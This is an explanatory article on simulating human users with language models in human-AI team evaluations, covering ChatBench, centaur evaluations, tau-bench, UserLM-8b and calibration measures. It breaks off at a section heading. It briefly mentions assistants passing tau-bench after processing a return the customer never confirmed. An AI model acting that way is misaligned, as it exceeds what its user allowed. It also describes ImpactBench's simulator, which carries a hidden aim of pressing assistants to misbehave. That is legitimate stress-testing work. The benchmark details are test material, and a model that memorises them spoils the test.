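# Simulating human collaborators with language models in human-AI team evaluations

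## What is a human-AI team evaluation, and why simulate the human?

A human-AI team evaluation is a test that scores what a person and an AI system achieve together on a task. Some researchers call it a centaur evaluation, after the half-human creature of Greek myth. The usual test of an AI system is a benchmark, in which the system completes a fixed set of questions or jobs by itself and gets a mark. Including a person makes the test slow and expensive, so several research groups have a second AI system play the human. This simulated user, or simulated collaborator, is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that researchers instruct or train to act as the person in an exchange with the system being tested, which is called the assistant.

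### Three scores from one task

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how people answer questions, such as high-school mathematics problems, with a chatbot's help. They took 396 questions from MMLU, an exam with four possible answers per question that AI developers have long used to compare language models, and recruited 650 people online for the main study. Participants answered some questions alone and others in conversation with an unnamed chatbot. They earned five dollars plus ten cents per correct answer. The researchers also gave each question directly to the chatbot fifty times.

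On the high-school mathematics questions, people working by themselves got 41 per cent right (the human-alone score), and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 85 per cent right without a person (the AI-alone score). People who went straight to GPT-4o for help got 70 per cent right, and people who first tried the question themselves got 73 per cent. Uplift is the team's score minus the human-alone score, so it was 29 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. Despite these large gains, the teams did worse than GPT-4o working alone from the full text of the question.

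Much of that loss came from the way people asked. The researchers had disabled copy and paste, to imitate someone asking a question from memory, and participants reworded the problem or left out facts that the answer depended on. Only 34 per cent of all conversations matched the benchmark's format, in which the user enters a near-exact version of the question, the chatbot answers and the user submits that answer. The AI-alone score also depends on how the model is told to reply. When the researchers made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as many public leaderboards do, its score on the same mathematics questions fell to about 50 per cent, well below the score of the human-AI pairs.

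Uplift also does not show how many answers improved and how many got worse. When participants answered the same question first alone and then with the chatbot, 54 per cent of wrong answers became right and 10 per cent of right answers became wrong. A right answer can become wrong through overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output or deferring to the AI when one should not. Testing the AI alone cannot detect overreliance, because it depends on how the person uses the output.

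A team score can also change how assistants compare. Averaged over the subjects in the study, GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, by 25 points when each worked alone. When people worked with the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had tried the question themselves first. A firm that could run the smaller model cheaply on its own machines might reasonably change its choice after seeing the team scores. Newer models have long overtaken both, so these figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to today's assistants.

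The three scores can also fall in a different order, with the team beating both of its members. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, gave 45 experienced programmers coding tasks with unclear requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. The AI systems alone solved 0.67 per cent, the programmers alone 18.89 per cent, and programmers with an AI coding assistant 31.11 per cent. The AI score was near zero by design, because Luo and colleagues kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5 per cent of its variants and other leading models at most 10 per cent. Their result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary programming work.

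| Task and assistant | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, GPT-4o (Chang and colleagues) | 41% | 85% | 70–73% | +29 to +32 |
| High-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B (Chang and colleagues) | 45% | 64% | 62–64% | +17 to +19 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B (Chang and colleagues) | 79% | 49% | 72–74% | −7 to −5 |
| Coding tasks chosen because AI alone fails (Luo and colleagues) | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | +12.2 |

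The negative uplift on moral scenarios is too small to rule out chance. Still, nothing guarantees that help from an assistant helps.

### The centaur evaluation and its production function

The term centaur evaluation comes from Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They want tests of human-AI teams because developers improve what benchmarks measure. Scoring AI systems working alone on human tasks will lead to systems that replace people, while scoring the team gives developers a reason to build systems that assist them. Team tests would also let researchers measure helpfulness or interpretability directly, by watching whether a user can act on what the system produces.

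Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three things the designer of a centaur evaluation has to specify. The first is the human, meaning who takes part and with what training. Competitors might bring their own person, or the organisers might use a pool of online workers or simulated humans. The second is the interface, which covers what the person and the model can each see and do, and how they submit their work. The third is the scoring rule, which can take into account the resources the pair used as well as the result. The designer can also ask for transcripts of the interaction, which help show where a collaboration went wrong.

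The two researchers borrow a tool from economics to compare assistants. A production function describes how much output a firm gets from given amounts of capital and labour. In the centaur version,

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where Y is the performance of the team on the task, K is the computing budget (counted, for instance, in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), L is minutes of human time, and the subscript i marks the assistant under test. The three scores are three points on this function. Setting K to zero gives the human-alone score fᵢ(0, L), setting L to zero gives the AI-alone score fᵢ(K, 0), and the team score is fᵢ(K, L). For GPT-4o on high-school mathematics these are 41, 85 and 70 to 73 per cent. One can also subtract the AI-alone score from the team score to see what the person adds to the machine, and in that example the answer is minus 12 to minus 15 points.

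The function's slope ∂fᵢ/∂L is the gain in performance from one more minute of human time, and ∂fᵢ/∂K is the gain from one more token. An employer would care about the first slope because two assistants may produce the same team score while one takes up twice as much of the worker's attention. Estimating this slope requires running the test at several time budgets, with enough participants at each. ChatBench did not vary the minutes people had, so an experiment like it yields only one team data point for each combination of assistant and way of working. The lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so the production function remains a proposal for how to report results.

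### Why the human is the bottleneck

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, team evaluations are rare because human studies are expensive, slow and harder to reproduce than automated benchmarks, and because many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that to run a human study, a research group must get approval from an ethics board, then recruit participants, coordinate them and measure what they do, whereas it can rerun a fixed set of questions on every new version of a model.

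For example, Chang and colleagues ran two pilots before the main ChatBench study, with 100 and 60 people. The later one was partly to check that a ten-cent bonus would not tempt participants to look up answers elsewhere. They had planned to test a third assistant, GPT-4o mini, but the first pilot showed no significant difference between it and GPT-4o, so they dropped it to collect more answers for each remaining model. In an automated benchmark, they could have included it by running a script again.

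Evaluations with human participants are hard to reproduce because people differ. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), online workers talked to AI assistants about a mathematics problem or a document they wanted to write, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Some pairs of workers happened to get the same assistant for the same mathematics problem. In 56 per cent of those pairs the ratings differed by more than one point, and in 35 per cent only one worker reached the correct answer. These percentages are rough because there were only 34 pairs, but with this much variation a small study can easily rank two similar assistants in the wrong order. A second study with new participants is also not strictly comparable with the first.

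For the same project, Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations from 107 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and workers earned about 20 dollars an hour. The total cost was around 10,000 dollars, including pilots, bonuses and the marketplace's commission. They put the human cost per conversation at 5.33 dollars for mathematics and 6.50 dollars for documents. A simulated user, for which they mostly used GPT-4o, cost at most 14 cents for mathematics and 17 cents for documents, less than 3 per cent as much.

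That percentage compares one finished conversation with another and leaves out the cost of establishing that a simulator can be trusted. The language-model calls in the study, which covered many variants of the simulator and the scoring of 18 assistants, cost about $50,000, five times as much as the human data. The better simulators also needed that human data, because Dou and colleagues based the user descriptions they gave the simulator on real conversations. A simulator saves money when it has already been checked against people and can be reused on tasks close enough to those it was checked on.

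### How far researchers would let simulation go

The most optimistic view is that simulated users can replace human participants in many evaluations. Dou and colleagues call them "an effective, low-cost substitute" because the ratings that assistants earned with simulated users fairly closely matched those they earned with real users, though they still regard human studies as the gold standard. They then used their best simulators to score 18 assistants, twice as many as the human participants had tried. One was GPT-5, a much stronger model than any in the human data. This further assumes that a simulator that tracks people's experience with older assistants also tracks it with newer ones, which the human data could not test.

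Some benchmarks already rely on language models to stand in for people. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures what human participation adds to the work of AI agents, and its main experiments use GPT-4.1 as the human. It also tested whether the benefit depended on that choice, using 60 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When three other models replaced GPT-4.1 as the user, the share of tasks solved still rose by an average of 19.4 percentage points over the agent working alone. The benefit therefore does not depend on one particular simulator, but all four simulated users were language models and may share habits that people don't have.

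*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) has no human role. Its assistants write advice for a weaker "worker" model, which then does the job. The worker does not pretend to be a person, so it is not strictly a simulated user, and the benchmark measures how well one model helps another.

Kulveit and colleagues want simulation to have a narrower job. They propose three tiers of evaluation:

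1. Standalone benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, for a basic check of what a system can do.
2. Surrogates of team evaluation, at moderate cost, for rapid improvement of a design for collaboration.
3. Team evaluation with real participants, for systems close to deployment and for setting a baseline in a new field of use.

Simulated users belong in the middle tier. Kulveit and colleagues expect current simulators to underrepresent people's cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and diversity, so they reject simulators as a replacement for real participants. They also expect that wider use will give researchers more reason to study how good the simulators are.

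Other researchers have reached much the same division of labour. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes scalable models of human users in its research agenda for programming assistants. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses simulated collaborators to test ways of organising a team, such as assigning responsibilities and structuring reviews, and treats the results as a source of hypotheses for later human studies. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists ran simulated participants through studies they knew well. They saw value in trying out a study this way before collecting human data, but insisted that the simulated results could not replace human evidence.

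Screening with simulated users can reject a design that would have worked well with people, and nobody would find out because rejected designs are never tested with people. Screening is safe only if simulated users rank designs in roughly the same order as people would, even if the scores themselves are off.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab doubts that simulators are ready even for this. In its view, the field does not yet have "widely trusted" human simulators that would make prototyping a centaur benchmark cheaper without a large sim-to-real gap. This gap is the difference between a test's results with simulated users and its results with real ones. The lab still lists simulated humans as an option for the human component, which is compatible with its doubts because a test format can include an option for a tool that does not exist yet. But the option is an awkward match for the production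 function, because a simulated user uses tokens and no human minutes. This raises the question of whether a test of what people contribute is still useful without them.

*Synthetic TLX* (2026), which uses simulated agents to forecast how demanding people will find a task, concludes that such agents cannot yet fully replace human participants. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or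 their own knowledge. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure, and Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with real users before releasing such systems to the public.

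## How is a simulated collaborator built and run?

A program passes messages in a loop between the simulated user and the assistant until the conversation ends. Researchers have to decide what information each model gets, when the conversation stops and what produces the score afterwards.

### The loop, step by step

Dou and colleagues divide the loop into a user model πᵤ, an assistant πₐ and a rater πᵣ. Before the conversation starts, the researchers give the user model its private information Iᵤ, such as a mathematics problem or the facts that a letter should contain. They may add a message style Sᵤ, which describes how this user writes and behaves. The assistant has its own information Iₐ, such as a company's rules on refunds. Iᵤ and Iₐ have to differ, because an assistant that already had all the user's information could do the task without a conversation.

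The user model writes first. Its message at turn t is yᵤᵗ, and the assistant's reply is yₐᵗ:

yᵤᵗ ~ πᵤ(· | Iᵤ, Sᵤ, Hₜ₋₁)

yₐᵗ ~ πₐ(· | Iₐ, Hₜ₋₁, yᵤᵗ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", the bar means "given", and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier messages from both sides. The program adds the new pair of messages to the history and repeats. At the end, the rater applies its scoring criteria to the full history or to an outcome o taken from it, such as the final answer or the finished document.

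Suppose the task is to write an email to a landlord. Iᵤ contains four facts: the heating broke on Monday, there is a newborn in the flat, two phone calls went unanswered, and the tenant wants a repair by Friday. Sᵤ specifies short messages that give details only in answer to a question. The user model first requests an email to the landlord about broken heating. The assistant asks when it broke and what the landlord should do. The user model answers that it broke on Monday and should be repaired by Friday. The assistant writes a polite email that includes both days, and the user model accepts it and ends the conversation. The rater checks the email against a list of the four facts, finds two, and gives half marks.

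The same assistant could have earned full marks with a user model that put all four facts in its first message, because the assistant would not have needed to ask good questions. The score depends on both models, although a benchmark reports it as the assistant's.

### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this loop for customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. The assistant works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and software tools for reading and changing a database. An early version of GPT-4 plays the customer.

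In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The assistant never sees this text, and the simulated customer never sees what the assistant does in the database. The conversation stops when the customer outputs a special marker. The assistant can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

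No language model rates the result. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the only correct one, which in this task records the return of the bottle and no other change. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. This check is fast and objective, but it works only if the instruction leaves a single correct ending, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote instructions until they found no more ambiguity. An assistant can still pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

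Because the simulator's wording varies from run to run, repeating a task also tests the assistant's consistency. If an assistant succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The average of this estimate over tasks is called pass^k. GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent. Single-run scores have since risen a lot. In *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 solved 84.5 per cent of the shop tasks.

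*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer must act as well as talk, using its own tools to operate a mock phone. When the assistant asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the simulator has to call the right tool, and the state of the phone determines what it can report back. Human annotators found simulator errors in 16 per cent of telecoms conversations, compared with 40 per cent in the shop setting and 47 per cent in the airline setting. Errors serious enough to make the task impossible occurred in 6, 12 and 13 per cent, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecoms rates to the tools, which leave the simulator less room to improvise. That is plausible, but serious errors occurred in only three of 50 telecoms conversations, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

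The stop marker often causes trouble. In J-tau, most failures caused by the simulator occurred because it ended the conversation before the assistant had finished. The rule on when to stop appeared only in the simulator's general guidelines. When Yano and colleagues gave it these guidelines in English instead of Japanese, simulator failures on the shop tasks fell by about half or more. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, then passed 305 of 342 trials as the assistant, up from 279.

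### Two jobs that can fail separately

In τ-bench, the simulator only writes the customer's messages. In many other tests, a language model also gives a rating in the user's place. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) evaluated these two jobs separately in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and fill in a survey after each conversation, then compared these people with 31 simulators.

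Some simulators were good at imitating people's ratings but bad at imitating their writing style. Among the 16 simulators in the paper's main results, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, although they were off by an average of 22 per cent of the scale. Its messages were the least human in style, scoring 22 out of 100 for similarity in features such as politeness and wordiness. Different groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other.

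Researchers can choose a good rater by testing candidates without the simulator, on conversations with real people. Dou and colleagues had five language models rate conversations between real people and assistants, then compared the models' ratings with those the people had given. They chose GPT-4o. When ratings were averaged over groups of similar conversations, its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.83 for mathematics tutoring and 0.89 for document writing (1 would mean the same order). The tutoring correlation was 0.77 when their best simulated students replaced the real ones, so most of the disagreement was already present when GPT-4o rated conversations with real students.

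### Ways to build the user model

The simplest construction is a plain role prompt, which tells a general-purpose model to act as the user and describes the task. It needs no human data. But developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and it shows in the messages, which tend to be long, polite and complete. Dou and colleagues compared the length of GPT-4o's messages under several prompts with that of real users' messages:

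| User model | Words per message, mathematics | Words per message, documents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role prompt | 87.6 | 77.5 |
| With a reasoning step | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| With a reasoning step and a length range | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| With a reasoning step and a user profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Real users | 15.5 | 32.6 |

In a reasoning step, the model writes private notes on the conversation before each message. Adding this step requires only a longer prompt and more computing, which raises the cost of a mathematics conversation from about 2 cents to 6. The step can help the simulator plan, but on its own it did not shorten the messages. Giving the model a target length range fixed that problem, though the researchers took the range from human conversations.

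A user profile requires more human data. For each real conversation, GPT-4o extracted the person's writing and interaction habits, along with how well they understood each mathematical concept (for tutoring) or what they wanted from the document (for document writing). To decide which habits to record, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten real conversations with ten simulated ones and list the differences. They ended up with 29 habits for tutoring and 28 for documents. Profiles brought the assistants' ratings closer to those from real users, but longer profiles were not always better. As the profile grew, the simulator followed fewer of the instructions about how to interact.

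Researchers can also make up a short persona without any data. The telecoms customers in τ²-bench include a patient 41-year-old office administrator and an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian. Assistants tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no persona, assistants did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so leaving out the persona does not produce an average customer.

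A different approach is to train a model on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built UserLM-8b from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They trained it to produce the users' messages rather than the assistant's replies. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b then learned to use this summary and the conversation so far to predict each user message and the point where the user stopped writing. A conversation with K turns gives K + 1 training examples, and the whole collection gave about a million.

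Naous and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained as an assistant, which worked better than starting from the chat version. The method needs a large number of real conversations. Training took 227 hours on four graphics processors, so it needs only modest computing power.

UserLM-8b stays in character better than a prompted assistant such as GPT-4o. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. UserLM-8b avoided answering in 94 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 39 per cent. UserLM-8b was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them, scoring 64 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both premature and missed endings, while GPT-4o scored 1.

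The choice of simulator had a large effect on the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but no real users did these tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with. UserLM-8b often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function, which GPT-4o rarely did.

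A simulator trained on general conversations may not carry over well to a specific job. Zhou and colleagues tested simulators on τ-bench, using an index of similarity to real users that combines behaviour, ratings and task outcomes. UserLM-8b, which was trained on general conversations, scored 62 out of 100, while a prompted GPT-4o scored 71. Chang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a simulator on their own ChatBench conversations. Such conversations match the task, but someone has to collect them first.

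The last option is to use a weaker model in the hope that its limits will resemble a person's. This can be set up without human data, but it needs evidence that the model makes mistakes where people do, and there is little so far. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) used the small Llama 3.1 8B as the customer in τ-bench, but as a fixed part of the test rather than to imitate human limits.

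Smaller models have some advantages as simulated collaborators. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o mini avoided answering in 80 per cent of cases, twice as often as GPT-4o. Yao and colleagues also suggest that a simulator's poor memory or arithmetic could count as realistic, since real users vary in skill and an assistant should be able to work with users of all skill levels. But a model may lose track of its instructions in ways that no customer would, and the resulting failure then counts against the assistant.

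### Why sounding real is a different test

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether assistants support or undermine their users' wellbeing, for example by guiding a student's reasoning or by simply doing the homework. The researchers chose a model to simulate the user based on realism. Six candidate models each played the user in ten scenarios, and five in-house experts rated the behaviour in each of the 60 scenario-model pairs from 1 to 10 without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with a standardised score of 0.42, ahead of Grok 4.3 with 0.04.

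ImpactBench's chosen simulator plans privately before each message, and a conversation lasts at most six turns. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judges the transcript without seeing the simulator's instructions, which include a hidden aim of getting the assistant to behave badly. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations found 81 per cent somewhat or very realistic, but found that 71 per cent put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. ImpactBench's failure rates may therefore be higher than those in everyday use.

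Yano and colleagues chose their simulator mainly for how rarely it made errors that distort the result. They ran three candidate simulators with three assistants, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes such as invented facts or information revealed too early. GLM-5.2 did best, with errors that affected the result in 18 to 24 per cent of conversations, against 34 to 52 per cent for the other two. They also checked that it did not make fewer errors when the assistant was also GLM-5.2.

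Realism ratings and outcome tests can disagree because a realism rating measures whether a person could have written the messages, while an outcome test measures whether assistants succeed as often as they do with people. If every simulated customer is patient, each transcript is believable, but the success rate comes out too high because no customer gives up halfway. A stilted message may still lead to the right result if it contains the same facts as a real customer's. A user model whose messages matched people's in content and frequency at every turn would pass both tests, but improving one aspect of its messages may not necessarily make the success rate more accurate.

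Experiments provide some evidence that a simulator can produce realistic results without writing like a person. In Zhou and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error, which is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with real people, compared over groups of tasks. Its error was 0.096, near the 0.081 between different groups of people, and GPT-5 was almost level at 0.102. Yet GPT-4o scored only 32 out of 100 for style. HumanLike-7B, a model fine-tuned for human-like behaviour, had the largest calibration error, 0.220. In ImpactBench, adding typing mistakes and irregular capitals to the simulator's messages had no clear effect on the share of failures found (a change of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.2 to 1.4).

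Outcomes are easier to check in τ-bench than in ImpactBench. Each τ-bench task has a correct final database, while checking ImpactBench's outcomes would require real people to have the same kinds of conversation. Expert ratings are a reasonable first filter for ImpactBench, but they cannot show that assistants would treat real users the way they treat simulated ones.

### Groups of simulated people

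Some assistants serve whole teams, for instance in a shared chat. Testing them requires simulating several people at once, so the loop needs a rule for who speaks next. In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (November 2026), Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues compared three ways of running such groups. Two use existing frameworks, Sotopia and TinyTroupe, which represent each member as a separate agent. In the third, which they call Scripted, a single process generates the whole group's conversation.

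GPT-4.1 simulated groups of three, five, seven or nine people. The members had either similar or diverse expertise, and their goal was to generate ideas, choose between options, negotiate or carry out a plan. Combining these options with three frameworks gives 96 settings, each with up to ten scenarios. GPT-5 then labelled every utterance, for example as a suggestion or a disagreement, and marked whether longer stretches showed signs of good collaboration, such as dividing up tasks. A manual check of 50 items of each kind found that 84 per cent of the utterance labels and all of the labels for longer stretches were correct.

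The goal had the clearest effect. Groups that had to carry out a plan talked more about time and technical coordination, while groups that had to make a decision did more to divide up the work. The effect of team size depended on the framework. In Scripted, consensus-building rose steadily with group size, perhaps because a single process writes every member's part and can easily make them agree. Whether members had similar or diverse expertise made no statistically significant difference, though the strict threshold (p ≤ 0.0005) could have hidden a modest effect.

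Disagreement and tension were rare in all three frameworks, and even negotiation did little to increase them. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the simulators produce too little friction. They had no human teams for comparison, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Still, an assistant meant to help teams settle disputes would get little practice with these groups.

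## Do simulated users give an AI system the same scores as real users?

Assistants usually succeed more often with simulated users than with real ones. Simulated users still tend to put assistants in roughly the right order, at least when the assistants differ clearly, but the quality ratings that language models give are often too generous. A simulator can get the level of a score right and the order of assistants wrong, or the reverse. These invented success rates show how:

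| Assistant | Real users | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 59% |
| B | 58% | 73% | 61% |
| C | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Simulator X overstates every assistant's score by 15 points, so a firm could not rely on it to forecast how many customers would get their problem solved, but could still use it to pick the best assistant. Simulator Y is never off by more than 3 points, yet it ranks the wrong assistant first. Neither column measures users' opinions of the conversation. A customer may get the refund and still find the assistant tiresome, so researchers have to check quality ratings separately.

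### Measuring errors in the level

For the calibration error, researchers usually group the tasks by difficulty. The formula weights each group's gap in success rates by its share of the tasks:

calibration error = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here |S_b| is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the assistant's success rates in that group with simulated and real users.

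Suppose there are 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. The assistant solves 95 per cent of the easy tasks with simulated users and 85 per cent with real ones. It solves 50 per cent of the hard tasks with simulated users and 30 per cent with real ones. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. The overall success rates, 77 and 63 per cent, also differ by 14 points.

Now suppose the simulated users are too difficult on the easy tasks, so that the assistant solves only 75 per cent of them. The overall simulated rate drops to 65 per cent, 2 points above the real rate. The calibration error is still 0.14, because it is calculated from groups of tasks and so counts two large errors that cancel out in the overall average.

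Errors can still cancel within a group, such as when the assistant fails on one task with real users and on a different one with simulated users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, therefore also check whether individual conversations end the same way with real and simulated users. They compared several ways of building simulators and found that the methods that produced the most humanlike messages were often not the ones that best reproduced the assistant's successes and failures.

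### 451 people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench, using Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. The participants and the 31 simulators all interacted with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. A shop that relied on the highest figure would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but get about 36.

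The transcripts suggest why the assistant succeeds more often with simulated users. In one task, a customer returning an air purifier is asked for identification. The human participant gave just a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. People also made accusations when things went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest politely that the assistant try something else. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the assistant. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not change one habit at a time to measure how much each adds to the success rate.

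Outside customer service, simulated users also ask for a lot at once. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, planning meals, choosing gifts and learning a skill. In every setting except gifts, simulated users were more likely to request a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step. Some of the difference may come from the assistants, because people talked to models from several companies and simulated users talked only to GPT models.

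Some simulators push back less than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had simulators write the user's next message. It compared how much more real and simulated users object when the assistant challenges their opinion than when it endorses it. The main GPT-based simulator changed its behaviour between the two cases far less than people did, and often repeated its request. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

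### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into one number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − calibration error)) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator's messages match people's in style, amount of information, clarification (such as hedging and asking questions) and reactions to errors. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, against 15.3 per cent of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. Eval is 100 minus the average gap between a model's quality ratings and people's, as a percentage of the scale.

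| Simulated user | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 errors | Eval | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| CoSER-8B (trained for role-play) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 0.109 | 67.2 |
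| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, 76.0, which is almost 17 points below the score for people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT family was an exception, as its scores generally rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

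The four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the leading general-purpose models. The assistant also succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, since the assistant fails when a simulated customer forgets what to ask for. They did not train a simulator on their own human conversations, so their results do not show how well a model trained for this task would do.

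A high index does not guarantee accurate scores. Four of its six parts describe messages, and only one concerns the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest index of the 18 proprietary models, but its calibration error was as low as the error between groups of people. Someone who only wanted to estimate GPT-5.2's success rate on these tasks would have gotten a more accurate estimate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with DeepSeek-V3.1.

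When GPT-5.1 rated the quality of people's conversations with the assistant, it overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall score by 18 per cent. It also gave higher ratings than people did for whether the customer would want to use the assistant again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task had succeeded, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

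People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of the database. They rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and the check may reject an acceptable solution that the task's designers did not foresee. So even a simulator perfectly calibrated on the database check would not show how satisfied customers are.

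Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the simulator by giving it instructions based on their findings. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the calibration error worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt on one model, so better instructions might still work.

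The study's main limit for comparing assistants is that people talked only to GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but only with simulated customers. They found that simulated customers' scores often differ from people's, but they could not test whether simulated customers also rank assistants differently.

### SimulatorArena and the order of assistants

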